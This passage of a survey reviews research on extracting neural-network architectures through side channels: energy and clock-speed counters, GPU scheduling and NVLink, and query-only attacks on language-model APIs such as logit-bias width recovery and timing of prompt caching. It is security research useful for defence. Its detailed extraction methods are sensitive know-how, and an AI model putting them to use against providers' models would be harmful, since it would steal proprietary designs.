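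This defence is weaker against an attacker who trains on compiled networks. Sun, Jiang and colleagues agree that earlier methods fail on networks with fused operations, and designed an attack for networks that TVM has optimised in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024). The attack first uses a neural network to learn how TVM fuses operations within and between layers, and predicts from a graphics processor's trace which operations ran. It then learns how operations follow one another and uses this to predict the sequence of layers.

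Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier extraction methods, both on image classifiers and on recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. Their attack targets the order of the layers, while DeepCache also recovers the layers' settings. Both attacks exploit the compiler's regularity. An attacker who can run the same compiler can produce as many labelled examples of its output as they need.

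## What else can an ordinary user on the same machine measure?

Two programs on the same machine share a power budget and limits on clock speed as well as a cache, and they may take turns on the same graphics processor. Operating systems and drivers report much of this activity so that administrators can manage the machine and developers can speed up their programs. An attacker with permission to read these reports does not need the victim's library code, shared memory or eviction sets. Some of these permissions have changed since researchers published the attacks.

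The readings are also much coarser than cache measurements, which limits what an attacker can learn. With enough detail, an attacker can work out the type and settings of each layer and so recover the architecture. With less detail, they may only be able to recognise a network they recorded earlier, as DeepRecon's decision trees did, which doesn't work on an unpublished design.

### Energy readings

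Intel processors keep running totals of the energy they have used, with separate totals for parts such as the cores and the main memory. Software reads them through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). According to Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, the totals update about once a millisecond. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used these totals to recover the architectures of networks running on a CPU.

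DeepTheft takes one reading per millisecond. Yan and colleagues probed the cache every 2,000 cycles, so on a 3 GHz chip they could take about 1,500 measurements in that time. To get more readings from each layer, the DeepTheft attacker sends a single query with a batch of 64 to 256 images. The average layer then runs for about a second, which gives roughly 1,000 readings.

In the test, the attacker and the victim model ran in separate containers, which are isolated environments on one operating system. The attacker did not know which core the victim was using, but didn't need to, because the energy total covers all the cores.

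#### Dividing the trace into layers

At a thousand readings per second, the boundaries between layers are hard to see. Gao and colleagues trained a neural network to label every reading with one of seven operations: convolution, batch normalisation (which rescales the numbers between layers), ReLU, max pooling, average pooling, a fully connected layer, or the addition at the end of a ResNet shortcut. Their network combines two existing designs. A U-Net, originally designed to outline objects in pictures, picks out characteristic shapes in the energy curve. A BiLSTM, which reads a sequence in both directions, uses the order of those shapes.

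Layers differ greatly in length. One convolution can take up more than half the trace, while a fully connected layer may leave only one or two readings. A network that learns only to label as many readings as possible correctly can therefore ignore the short layers. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = reading-by-reading error − λ × log(P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × … × P<sub>n</sub>)

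P<sub>1</sub> is the average probability that the network gives to the correct label over all the readings of the first layer, and so on for the other layers. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term and is normally 1. Suppose the network gives the correct label an average probability of 90% on each of two long layers but only 10% on a third layer. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, however few readings the third layer has, so training has to improve the predictions for that layer.

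Both designs and the extra term were necessary. With a small training set of 500 architectures, the full method scored 96.2% for the sequence of operations. It scored 83.6% without the extra term, and the BiLSTM alone scored 54.5%. The BiLSTM came from an earlier attack that used a magnetic probe to take at least 47,000 readings per second.

#### Working out the settings

Most settings have only a few likely values, such as filter widths of 1, 3, 5 or 7, so a classifier can choose among them. The number of filters has too many likely values for that, so Gao and colleagues use the layer's energy trace to estimate how much arithmetic it did, which the trace closely follows. As in GANRED's formula for the number of operations, the amount of arithmetic is proportional to the number of filters, so they can solve for that number once they know the other settings.

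In the VGG-16 layer from the earlier sections, each filter needs 128 channels × 9 weights × 3,136 positions, or about 3.6 million multiplications per image. If the attacker estimates that the layer does a billion multiplications per image, that implies about 277 filters. DeepTheft rounds this to the nearest power of 2 on a logarithmic scale, which gives the correct answer, 256. Any estimate from 182 to 362 filters would have given the same result.

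The rounding makes the attack tolerant of errors, but only for conventional designs, because it would turn a layer with 100 filters into one with 128.

#### How well it worked

Gao and colleagues generated 11,152 architectures of up to 152 layers, including variants of VGG and ResNet and random combinations of layers. They trained DeepTheft on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest.

It scored 99.75% on the sequence of operations. This score is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the recovered sequence, so 99.75% means about one correction per 400 operations. For the settings, the average F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases that the attacker finds, was 99.6%. The score was lowest for the number of filters, at 98.9%.

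This is a broader test than DeepCache's two networks, and the random designs show that DeepTheft does more than recognise famous models. But the conditions helped the attacker:

- **The same machine.** The training traces came from the victim's own computer. On a different Intel processor, the score for the sequence fell to 59.8%. It recovered to 97.6% after Gao and colleagues retrained the system with 500 traces from the new processor.
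- **Little other activity.** A web server in a third container lowered the score from 98.1% to 94.8% on a smaller test set. A program designed to put heavy load on the memory lowered it to 46.7%.
- **Large batches.** If running time is proportional to the number of images, the average layer would leave only 4 to 16 readings for a single image, and many short layers would leave none. Gao and colleagues report no results for single images, so a service that accepts one image per query may be much harder to attack.

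### Who can read the energy counters now?

When Linux first offered these readings in 2013, any logged-in user could see them. Researchers then showed with the PLATYPUS attack that energy readings could reveal secret data, and in November 2020 a patch listed in the Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 5.9.8* (2020) restricted them to the administrator account, root. DeepTheft later relied on a gap this patch left open.

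The gap was in containers, where a program running as root normally counts as root outside the container too, though it sees less of the system (GitHub's *GHSA-jq35-85cj-fj4p*, 2023). Docker, a widely used container system, let such programs read the energy files. Gao and colleagues reported this to Docker in July 2023, and Docker hid the files by default that October, in version 24.0.7 and in updates to older versions. In December, GitLab's *GMS-2023-6564* (2023) reported the same exposure in containerd, another container system.

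| Where the attacker's program runs | Access to the energy counters on an updated system |
|---|---|
| In an ordinary user's account on Linux | No |
| In a container with default settings | No |
| In a container with special privileges | Yes |
| In a rented virtual machine | Only if the provider passes the counters through |

Recent work supports the first three rows. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) states that measuring energy on a cluster requires root privileges and a privileged container on each machine, though it wrongly describes DeepTheft as stealing weights. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), Aaryan and Zhou tried to read the energy files as an ordinary user on an Intel workstation and were denied access.

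Access to the energy counters is less certain in a virtual machine. A customer is usually root inside their own virtual machine, so the Linux patch does not stop them, but the provider's software can block access. In 2023, Gao and colleagues could read the counters on six large types of Amazon virtual machine but not on six smaller ones. On one of the large types, they recorded a network's energy trace, which looked like the one from their own machine. They did not report an attack from one customer's virtual machine on another's.

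Even an attacker with access may get distorted readings. Intel adds random noise to them when the administrator turns on a filter or, in most cases, when the processor's protected mode for secret data is active. Over intervals of 100 milliseconds, the filtered readings typically differ from the true ones by 5% to 15%. DeepTheft takes readings a hundred times as often, and Gao and colleagues report no test with the filter on.

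An ordinary user can no longer carry out DeepTheft on an updated Linux system. The attack still works in principle on old installations, in privileged containers and wherever a cloud provider exposes the counters.

### Clock speed as a substitute

A processor continually adjusts its clock speed to save energy and stay within limits on power and temperature. Different layers use different amounts of power, so the clock speed changes as a network runs. *DF-SCA* (2022) used clock-speed readings on Linux to identify websites and those on Android to count keystrokes.

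Gao and colleagues recorded all 11,152 architectures again, this time measuring clock speed a thousand times per second. The attacker and the victim were ordinary processes on Ubuntu, with no container and no special rights. The clock-speed traces looked different from the energy traces, but after retraining, DeepTheft scored 99.0% for the sequence of operations. Gao and colleagues do not give separate results for the layers' settings, so the evidence that clock speed reveals a whole architecture is weaker than the evidence for energy readings.

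The clock-speed version matters more today because its signal is still widely available. Aaryan and Zhou found that an ordinary user could read processor temperature and clock speed on the same workstation that blocked access to the energy counters. The user could also read the temperature, power use and clock speed of the workstation's recent NVIDIA graphics processor.

Aaryan and Zhou could tell eight known workloads apart with 95.8% accuracy, using ten readings per second over 25 seconds. Four were image classifiers and four were other tasks, such as matrix multiplication. Clock speed alone gave an F1 score of 79%, and the graphics processor's power use alone gave 71%.

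These readings are too slow to show separate layers, so they were used to recognize whole networks. In a further test, closer to DeepTheft's aim, the attack identified which of four small networks was running with an F1 score of 91%, but this test used only 32 recordings. The F1 score for the four image classifiers fell from 96% to 58% when another program shared the graphics processor.

Removing access to the clock-speed readings would not end the leak. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) points out that access restrictions cannot stop the leakage that occurs when a processor slows down to stay within its limits. A slower clock also slows the attacker's program, so the attacker can detect the change by timing a fixed task in that program. This signal is less direct than the readings, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether it is good enough to recover an architecture.

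### Sharing a graphics processor

The signals so far come mainly from the CPU, but the largest networks do their arithmetic on graphics processors. Two programs can share a graphics processor in several ways. By default, NVIDIA's scheduler gives the whole processor to one program for a short time slice, then to the next. Multi-Process Service instead lets several computing programs run at once. Some server chips also support Multi-Instance GPU, which divides the hardware into separate partitions.

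Without such partitions, an attacker can measure when a victim's program pushes the attacker's data out of a cache, slows down a shared connection or makes the attacker's program wait for a turn. The driver may also report how much memory is free, or offer performance counters, which count events such as cache misses and memory reads.

#### Performance counters

*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) extended a 2018 study in which the same researchers used these counters to spy on other programs. A program could see only the counters for its own work, but the victim's activity affected them. For example, if the victim pushed the attacker's data out of the cache, the attacker's count of cache misses went up. This resembles Prime+Probe, except that the processor does the counting. The researchers used such totals because a graphics processor runs thousands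 of threads at once, which makes it difficult to attack a single cache set.

They describe the attack as reconstructing a network's internal structure. Gao and colleagues summarise the result more narrowly, as finding the number of neurons in the input layer. This is much less of the architecture than Cache Telepathy recovered from a CPU.

NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. In 2020, Wei and colleagues bypassed the restriction in *Leaky DNN*. Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the attacker rented a virtual machine that shared a graphics processor with the victim's and installed an older driver without the restriction. The attack also exploited the delays when the processor switches between programs, which *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* identifies as the attack's main signal. Slowing the victim down let the attacker collect more measurements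 of each operation. Wei and colleagues inferred the layers and settings of three networks during training, the deepest of which was VGG-16.

#### Connections between graphics processors

Large networks often run on several graphics processors, which exchange data over fast links. Dutta and colleagues had attacked the caches in such systems. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) attacked NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between the processors, so the attacker did not have to share a processor with the victim.

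In one method that needs no special rights, the attacker repeatedly sends a fixed amount of data over the link and times each transfer. Transfers take longer when the victim is also using the link. This works when both programs run in the same virtual machine or on the same undivided computer.

The other method uses NVLink's performance counters. Zhang and colleagues found that some of these count only the attacker's data, but others count everyone's. The shared totals, which are available separately for each link, show the size and direction of the victim's transfers. Reading these totals requires a driver without NVIDIA's restriction. On Google's cloud, a customer could install such a driver in their own virtual machine and observe traffic from another virtual machine, even though the two did not communicate.

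With these signals, Zhang and colleagues distinguished 18 known programs, including some deep-learning ones, with an F1 score of 97.8%. They also identified which cartoon character a 3D graphics program was drawing in another virtual machine, with an F1 score above 88%. They did not recover an architecture in either case. Traffic between processors might reveal how an owner has divided a large network among them, but testing this would require a different experiment.

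#### The length of a turn

The attack by Kim and colleagues, presented in 2026, measures how long the victim keeps the processor at each turn. It doesn't need performance counters or competition for a cache or link.

On the three graphics cards they tested, a program could run for about 2.1 milliseconds before the scheduler gave another program a turn. The attacker runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds, slightly too long for one turn. The scheduler interrupts it, runs the victim and then lets the loop finish:

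elapsed time = 2.5 ms + length of the victim's turn + about 0.2 ms of overhead

If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim ran for about 0.5 milliseconds, and if it takes 4.5, the victim ran for about 1.8. Repeating the loop produces a series of turn lengths, which vary with the victim's work.

Kim and colleagues recorded 20 well-known networks during training and taught a classifier to tell them apart. It reached an average F1 score of 94.4%, and changing the training images made little difference. Other programs running on the processor lowered the score more, to an average of 85.9% when the amount of background activity was the same in training and testing, and to as low as 50.2% when it differed.

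Each measurement takes several milliseconds, during which a graphics processor may run several layers. This makes it harder to recover individual layers than to recognise the overall pattern of a known network. The attack fails if the victim has its own hardware partition.

| Attack | Permission required | What it revealed about neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Access to performance counters, which ordinary users then had | Part of an architecture: the size of one layer |
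| *Leaky DNN* | Administrator rights in the attacker's own virtual machine, to install an older driver | Architectures of three networks |
| Zhang and colleagues, by timing | Permission to send data over the shared link | Which known program was running |
| Zhang and colleagues, by counters | An unrestricted driver | Which known program was running |
| Kim and colleagues | Permission to run programs on the shared processor | Which of 20 known networks was in training |

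The only attack in the table that recovered whole architectures relied on an old driver and fairly shallow networks. The newer attacks by Zhang and Kim show that graphics processors still leak information, but not that an ordinary user can recover an unknown architecture from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the P100 and V100, two older data-centre chips, and left newer versions of NVLink for later work. Kim and colleagues tested consumer graphics cards. Neither experiment shows what an attacker could measure on the chips and links that now run the largest models. *Energon* (2025) uses the power use and temperature of graphics processors to target a more current type of network, the transformer, which underlies modern language models.

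### Searching for new signals automatically

Researchers found most of these signals by hand. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used AI language models to search for signals in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Their system, SCAgent, works in three stages:

1. An AI agent uses an app as a person would, and a language model picks out activities that may be private, such as planning a trip or recording health data. The agent explores the Android version of each app because agents for iPhones are less developed.
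2. A language model reads system documentation and proposes measurements that might reveal those activities. A checker rejects any that contradict the documentation, need rights the attacker lacks or fail to distinguish the activities in a small test. The reasons go back to the language model, which then makes new proposals.
3. The system records the remaining signals on an iPhone and uses a pretrained model to classify them, so that it needs only a few examples of each activity.

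In this threat model, the attacker gets the victim to install an apparently harmless app that has a reason to run in the background, such as an audio player. The app requests no permissions that need the user's approval. It can use only the values that iOS returns to ordinary apps and how long iOS takes to return them. The study does not cover direct cache attacks or power measurements.

SCAgent found 39 previously unreported ways to make measurements across 24 system interfaces. Using all its signals, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7% accuracy. Without the signals known from earlier iPhone research, its accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. Most tests used older versions of iOS, but a smaller test on version 26.4.2 reached 82.0% for apps and 96.5% for websites.

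These tests again measured recognition, and the targets were apps and websites rather than neural networks. An attacker could have a similar system search a server's operating system for signals that reveal a different target, such as the start of a convolution, but Xu and colleagues didn't try this. Their results do suggest that removing the known signals one by one could leave others that an automatic search would find.

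### Signals that reveal the input

The same kinds of measurement can also reveal a user's input to a network. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, running on a user's own computer. The attacker wants to learn about the picture, not the model's architecture.

Some of these models divide a picture into tiles according to its shape and add one reduced view of the whole. A tall picture may need two tiles and a square one four, so the model processes three images for the tall picture and five for the square one. In Hadad's tests, square pictures took about 2.3 times as long to process as tall or wide ones. An attacker without special rights can detect this difference from ordinary readings of processor activity.

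To learn more about the content, the attacker counts misses in the last-level cache. The counts help distinguish detailed pictures, such as X-rays, from sparse ones, such as pages of text. Hadad found that this signal was weaker on a processor with a larger cache. The method requires a Linux setting that lets ordinary users read the CPU's performance counters. Hadad assumes that AI developers often leave this setting on.

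Models that divide their input into tiles also complicate architecture extraction. The image classifiers that earlier attacks targeted run the same layers and do the same amount of work for every picture of a given size, but with tiling, two traces may differ because of the architecture or because of the pictures. An attacker who can choose the input can keep its shape fixed, but one who must wait for other people's queries first has to work out which traces are comparable.

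## What can an attacker learn by sending queries alone?

Most people who use a commercial model have access only to its prediction API. Unlike the GANRED attacker, they can send as many inputs as they can pay for but have no program running on the model's machine. They have to work from the answers and how long they take to arrive. For some large language models, this has been enough to find one important dimension exactly and to estimate a few others.

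### Early attacks on prediction APIs

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. One of their methods works by solving equations and applies to logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then converts the sum into a probability by a fixed formula. The attacker can reverse the formula, so a reported confidence of 80% means that the sum was ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. A model with 20 inputs has 20 weights and one constant, so 21 suitable queries give enough equations to find them all. The attacker can write down these equations only if they already know that the model is a logistic regression, and decision trees needed a different method.

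*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a sequence of queries can reveal facts about a network's architecture and training, and that these facts help an attacker make adversarial inputs.

In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) trained statistical models to predict a network's number of layers from its total running time, which usually grows with the number of layers. They then searched automatically for a matching architecture. On networks similar to VGG, the resulting substitute came within 5% of the target's test accuracy. The substitute may still have had different layers, because different architectures can be equally accurate. A single total time also cannot distinguish a deep, narrow network from a shallow, wide one.

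### How a language model's scores reveal its width

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. A final layer then turns the hidden vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

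z = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, z is the list of scores, and W is a fixed matrix of weights with one row per token and one column per number in h. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, which is the length of h. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while Meta's LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Tens of thousands of scores therefore depend on only a few thousand numbers.

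Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this fact into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did so at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

#### A model with five tokens and a width of two

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The table shows its weights and the scores for three prompts.

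| Token | Weights | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | −1, 2 | 3 | −1 | 7 |

The attacker sees the scores but not the weights or hidden vectors. They ask whether the third list of scores is a mixture of the other two, *a* times the first plus *b* times the second. Tokens A and B give two equations:

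- *a* + 3*b* = −1
- 2*a* + *b* = 3

The solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = −1. This mixture correctly predicts 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for token C, 2 × 0 − 5 = −5 for D and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for E. Such a match would be very unlikely if the five scores could vary freely. Further prompts also give mixtures of the first two lists, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The first two lists are not multiples of each other, so a hidden vector of only one number could not produce both, and the width is therefore two.

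The same reasoning works at any size. If the attacker places the responses to *n* prompts side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others. It cannot exceed the width, and it equals the width if W and H both have full rank, which is almost always true once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts.

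Real scores contain rounding errors, so no response is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how far the responses spread in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop towards zero. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 and the true width is 768, but closer inspection showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

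#### Getting the scores out of a real API

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities instead of raw scores, and only for the five most likely tokens. The model computes log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every score in a response, so an attacker can cancel this amount by subtracting a reference token's log-probability from each of the others. The resulting differences are still linear functions of the hidden vector, so they cannot span more dimensions than the model's width.

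To see more than five tokens, the attacker used a setting called logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Adding a large bias B to four tokens lifts them into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. For each lifted token *i*:

z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>R</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>R</sub> − B

The y values are the log-probabilities that the API reports. If B is 50 and the API reports −1.2 for token *i* and −44.2 for R, then the true score of *i* relative to R is 43 − 50 = −7. The attacker repeats this for other tokens, four per query, until they have scores for slightly more tokens than the model's width. They don't need the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, the attack takes about 2,048 scores for each of about 2,048 prompts, or roughly a million queries at four scores each.

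#### What the attack recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Queries (upper limit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | 40 million | $800 |

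OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

They also recovered the final matrix W of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to an ambiguity that no query can resolve. In the toy model, doubling the first column of weights while halving the first hidden number would leave every score unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the scores which version is real. They estimated that the same attack on the two gpt-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not run it, to protect the weights.

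The attack did not reveal the number of layers or anything inside them. It works because the model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers include non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In nearly 6,000 responses, the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty responses would have pushed the reading up. The tradition is weak evidence, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two. A width of 4,608, three times babbage-002's, would fit the reading without any faulty responses. They also suggested, without measuring it, that the model uses about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with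 a width of 4,096 have about that many.

### What providers expose now

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other changes, blocking queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. An attacker with only logit bias can still work out a token's score by finding how much bias makes it the model's answer, but the attack then costs about ten times as much as it does with both.

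Sources differ on how much information and control providers still give users. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model chose, and no longer accept logit bias. However, OpenAI's current API reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists both logit bias and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. The page's examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, but according to the page, support for the listed options varies between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

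Customers' tests suggest that the warning matters. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed. Other GPT-5 models returned an error that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities. This combination has the same effect as the restriction that Carlini and colleagues suggested. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra cannot turn reasoning off, so it would not return log-probabilities if reasoning models still do not support them.

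Reasoning is also an obstacle because the attack needs many scores from the same hidden vector, and a model that writes a different chain of reasoning before each answer produces a different hidden vector each time.

Practice varies among other providers:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the services they could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. These included all the available xAI models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but also many open models, whose architectures are public anyway.
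- Google's own Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, but its Vertex AI cloud service did, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026).
- *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes that commercial APIs often stop at the top 20 tokens.

These surveys do not check whether the same models also accept logit bias, so they do not show that the original attack would still work.

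#### Finding the width without logit bias

NightVision, the attack by Ellis and colleagues, needs only the log-probability of the token the model chose. The attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. The model picks its next token partly at random, so each reply may give the log-probability of a different token. The attacker does this for 20,000 prompts, up to a million times each, and keeps a set of tokens that have appeared under every prompt in a large group. The log-probabilities for those tokens and prompts form a complete table, and the attacker looks for the drop as before.

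NightVision prompts the model with odd strings of characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, because almost any token might follow them. An ordinary sentence would work poorly because the model would keep producing the same few tokens.

On 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The largest errors were between 49% and 64%, possibly because even this many samples had not revealed enough tokens.

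NightVision typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. At the GPT-4.1 input price that Chauvin and colleagues give, $3 per million tokens, this would cost $1.2 million. Removing logit bias has therefore made the measurement much more expensive, and the result is now an estimate instead of an exact value. Ellis and colleagues did not test NightVision on a commercial model.

### What response times reveal

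A model's response time can reveal facts that its scores do not. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied prompt caching, which is unrelated to the processor's cache. A provider can store the intermediate results from processing a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses the stored results for that part and responds sooner.

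To detect prompt caching, researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second prompt that shared its first 95%, and timed how long the second response took to start. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. In September and October 2024, they found caching at eight of 17 providers. At seven of these, one customer's prompt could speed up another's, so an attacker could learn whether someone else had recently sent a particular text. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes.

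One result concerned architecture. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a list of numbers that software can use for search. OpenAI had not disclosed whether it was an encoder or a decoder, the two common designs for such models:

- In an encoder, the intermediate results for each token depend on the whole text. Changing the last word changes all of them, so the provider cannot reuse any.
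- In a decoder, the results for each token depend only on the tokens before it. The results for a shared beginning stay valid when the ending changes.

The model responded faster when two texts shared only their beginning, a speedup that an encoder could not produce. Gu and colleagues also checked that the output changed with the ending, so the service was not returning a stored answer. They concluded that the model is a decoder, assuming it is a transformer.

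A speed-up is evidence of caching, but its absence does not rule caching out. DeepSeek's API reported that it had reused cached text, yet its response times showed no difference. The embedding models from Google, Cohere and Mistral also showed no speed-up, so the test reveals nothing about their design. Separate caches for each customer would protect other people's prompts but not the architecture, because an attacker can run the test entirely on their own prompts. To hide the architecture, the provider would have to turn caching off or delay the faster responses.

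#### Estimating the number of layers

Ellis and colleagues also use response times to estimate depth. In each layer, a transformer compares the tokens of the prompt with one another, so for very long prompts the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. They model the time to the first token as:

time ≈ α + β × layers × (prompt length)² × width

The attacker first times open models of known size to find α and β. They then time the victim model on prompts of different lengths and use the estimated width to solve for the number of layers.

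The timing reveals only the product of the number of layers and the width, so an attacker who gets one wrong will get the other wrong too. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the product is 131,072. If the attacker thinks the width is 2,048, they will conclude that the model has 64 layers.

Even with the correct width, the estimated number of layers was wrong by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion weights, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones. One family, Qwen 3.5, needed a different β from the others. A commercial provider's β is even harder to find because it depends on the chips, the software and how the provider divides the work. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested the method across different serving systems.

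They then calculate the total number of weights from the width and depth. By default, the formula uses the proportions of Llama 3 8B, which has about 13 × width² weights per layer plus two large tables for the vocabulary. The total would be wrong for a model with different proportions, even if the width and depth were right.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Two other methods from 2026 need only the text of the answers, so limits on log-probabilities do not stop them. Both estimate the total number of weights, which narrows down the possible architectures but still leaves many.

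In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks models obscure factual questions, such as what year a little-known institution was founded. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning and has to store them in its weights, so larger models tend to know more. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of closed models, with a 90% margin of error of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

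Refusing to answer lowers a model's measured accuracy, and a drop of five percentage points halves its estimated size. The estimates for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how often it supplies the right next word when given short fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible. For 19 open models that use all their weights for every token, each estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The method usually underestimates the size of these models, so Nikolić reports only lower limits for closed models.

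The two methods' central estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18. Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion weights, with a range from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. Nikolić's calibration curve gives 122 billion, with a lower limit of 111 billion, which is consistent with Li's range. Among the 16 open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested, the largest underestimate was about fivefold. Correcting for an error that large would raise the GPT-4.1 estimate to just over 600 billion, still slightly below Li's range. At least one of the methods probably works less well on GPT-4.1 than on the models used to calibrate that method.

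### Which facts have needed co-location

| Architectural fact | From queries alone | From a program on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width of a language model | Exact with logit bias; about 23% off on average without it | Not shown |
| Number of layers | Rough estimates from response times | Exact for the networks GANRED attacked |
| Total number of weights | Within a factor of about three, at best | Follows from a complete list of layers |
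| Encoder or decoder | Shown for one embedding model | Not shown |
| Type, order and settings of every layer | Some attributes, but no complete list | Complete lists for several image classifiers |
| Shortcuts between layers | Not shown | Recovered for some networks |

The two columns mostly describe different kinds of network. The image classifiers that GANRED and DeepCache attacked have layers of many different sizes, so an attacker who knew the width of the last layer would learn little about the others. A typical language model repeats the same block dozens of times at a constant width. Its width, number of layers and a few proportions describe most of its architecture, so a query attack that found all of these exactly would come close to what GANRED achieved on VGG. So far, query attacks have found only the width that precisely.

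It is also unclear whether an attacker on the same server could learn more about a large language model than queries alone reveal. Carlini and colleagues cite *Leaky DNN* as evidence that such an attacker can find the size of every hidden layer in one, but the deepest network in that experiment was VGG-16, which is far smaller than a large language model.

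## How often can an attacker share a processor with a valuable model?

GANRED and DeepCache work without shared memory or access to the victim's library code, but the attacker must still run a program on the victim's processor. Researchers have done this on some cloud services for less than $30, though they set up the victims themselves and none was a neural network. The largest models mostly run on hardware that other customers cannot easily share, so the attack is better suited to small models on shared machines.

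### Getting onto the victim's machine

Cloud providers rent out parts of physical machines, so several customers can share one. When a customer starts a virtual machine or container, the provider's scheduler picks a physical machine with enough free capacity. The customer can choose a region and a size, but usually not the physical machine. An attacker therefore has to learn how the scheduler behaves, start many virtual machines or containers, and check whether any of them share a physical machine with the victim.

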